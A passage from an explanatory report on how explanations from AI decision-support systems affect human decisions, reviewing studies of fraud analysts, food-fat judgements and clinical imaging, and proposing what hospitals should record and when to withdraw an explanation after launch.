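| Accuracy | 76.6% | 82.2% | 80.9–83.2% | 81.2–82.7% |
| Fraudulent orders caught | 48.6% | 49.3% | 38.4–40.5% | 29.9–38.7% |
| Average time per order | 79.2 s | 51.3 s | 57.7–67.3 s | 56.3–62.2 s |

(The ranges cover the three real explanations and the two placebos.)

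In every condition, the analysts were less accurate than if they had approved every order, but they lost less money. The score raised accuracy, whereas it had lowered it in the first experiment. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy or revenue lost, but they slowed the analysts by about 12 seconds per order on average, or more than three hours per 1,000 orders. These times include an assumed ten minutes for each escalation. The placebos gave similar results to the real explanations.

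The analysts' opinions did not match these results. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27–36% with real explanations. They rated the information much lower when it included a placebo, but their decisions were no worse by the main measure.

Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several features of the design at once, nobody can tell which one altered the result. Both experiments also have weaknesses that a hospital should avoid. With only three analysts, the researchers could not randomly assign people to groups. All three analysts worked through the stages in the same order, with the placebos near the end of the second experiment, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then. Each condition in the second experiment had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the lower share of fraud caught with explanations could be due to chance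 or to real harm. The reported results of both experiments combine cases with right and wrong advice, and the score was not a verdict that an analyst could accept or reject.

### Measures that cannot replace decisions

Testing how an explanation affects decisions is expensive, so researchers often ask people how much they trust an explanation, which type they prefer, or whether they can predict what the system will say. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these substitutes with actual decisions. The task was to judge whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage. A simulated AI system, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

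In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the system's answer. In another, people made the judgement themselves, and 65 of them received advice with both types of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Listed ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the system's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
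| Correct decisions when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A developer who tested only how accurately people predicted the system's answers would have found no difference between the two types of explanation. One who asked the decision-makers which type they preferred would have chosen the ingredients, and most decision-makers also said they trusted the system more with them. But people who saw the ingredients did significantly worse when the advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the system's answer, but can skip it when making a decision.

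Even asking participants to think aloud may change the result. When 11 people thought aloud during the decision task, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. A hospital that wants to hear nurses' reasoning should therefore measure their decisions in a separate session.

Ratings of how plausible a heatmap looks have the same problem. Clinicians rated 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the review cannot show whether its heatmaps would be just as plausible and persuasive when the model was wrong.

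### Safety tests and use in hospitals

In medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues found that only six of 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two had positive results, two negative, one mixed, and one found no effect. Both positive results came from Cabitza and colleagues' designs for preventing overreliance. One negative result was the 86% compliance in Bergomi and colleagues' study, but that rate shows that the explanations did harm only if clinicians followed advice less often when it came without an explanation.

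The other negative result is more informative about explanations. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed information about an AI system's breast cancer diagnoses. According to Ud Din and colleagues, accuracy was lower with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the advice.

In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues surveyed 45 emergency physicians at two California hospitals in April and May 2020. They collected 202 responses about individual X-rays but did not record diagnoses before and after the physicians saw the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues also say that these physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing heatmaps, but the original paper does not support that claim.

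In 41 of the responses (20%), the physician said the heatmap had contributed to a decision. Twelve of these mentioned the treatment plan, 11 further tests, and six the final diagnosis. Some physicians reported ordering COVID-19 tests because of the system, and some of those tests came back positive. The survey had no comparison group, and physicians could choose not to answer, so these figures show what physicians believed, not whether their decisions improved.

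The study also cannot isolate the effect of an explanation, because the heatmap was the only advice physicians received. It showed the estimated probability of pneumonia at each point in the lungs, with no separate score or label. Removing the heatmap would have left physicians with an ordinary X-ray and no advice.

More recent hospital studies leave similar gaps. In 2025, Bashir and colleagues asked 46 clinicians at six hospitals about explanations for ultrasound scans of fetal growth, and the clinicians found them useful in about three-quarters of cases. Liu, Zhou and colleagues reported, also in 2025, that grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres was more accurate with an explainable system. Ud Din and colleagues cite this as evidence that explanations can work in practice, but only a comparison with grades shown without explanations could establish how much the explanations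 contributed. Ud Din and colleagues also found no imaging study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they got better at judging the advice or stopped reading the explanations.

### What to record after launch

An explanation that passes its trial may stop working when the hospital buys a new scanner, the developer updates the model or nurses grow used to the display. Few participants in the heart sound study mentioned the system's decline unprompted, so a hospital can't rely on its staff to report such changes. For each piece of advice, it should record:

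- the advice, the explanation shown, and the versions of the software that produced them
- whether the operator opened the explanation, and how long the decision took
- whether the operator accepted, changed, rejected or escalated the advice
- what later turned out to be true, where anyone can establish it

The overall override rate is of little use. Suppose the system gives 1,000 pieces of advice, 50 of them wrong, and nurses override 60. They may have caught 40 mistakes and rejected 20 pieces of correct advice, or caught 10 and rejected 50. The hospital needs to know how often nurses override known errors and how often they reject correct advice.

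Finding the errors takes deliberate effort, because the operator's decision can hide them. If a nurse calls a doctor and the patient stays stable, the alarm may have been false or the treatment may have worked. If a fraud analyst blocks an order, the retailer may never learn whether it was legitimate. A hospital can ask specialists to review a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice. It can also give nurses archived cases with known answers during training.

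Monthly figures will vary by chance. If nurses normally override 35% of wrong advice and the hospital identifies 50 errors a month, the observed rate could easily fall between 22% and 48%. With 300 errors over six months, the range narrows to about 30–40%. A hospital that reacted to every bad month would often withdraw an explanation that was still working, so it should set its rules for withdrawal in advance and base them on enough cases.

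Some faults justify withdrawing an explanation immediately, without waiting for statistics. One is an explanation that shows another patient's readings. Another is a software update after which the explanation no longer passes the developer's tests of faithfulness. For gradual changes, a hospital might withdraw an explanation under any of these conditions:

- operators catch fewer known errors than they did with unexplained advice in the trial, by more than chance would explain
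- operators reject more right advice than before, and the resulting harm outweighs the benefit of catching more errors
- decisions take longer than the task allows, or the extra time brings no measurable benefit

Comparing current results with an old trial can mislead because the patients, staff or model may have changed since. A hospital could instead turn off the explanation, but not the alarm, on randomly chosen shifts. If nurses catch fewer errors only on shifts with the explanation, the explanation is probably the cause. If they do worse on both kinds of shift, the hospital should check the alarm's accuracy, since removing the explanation wouldn't fix a faulty alarm.
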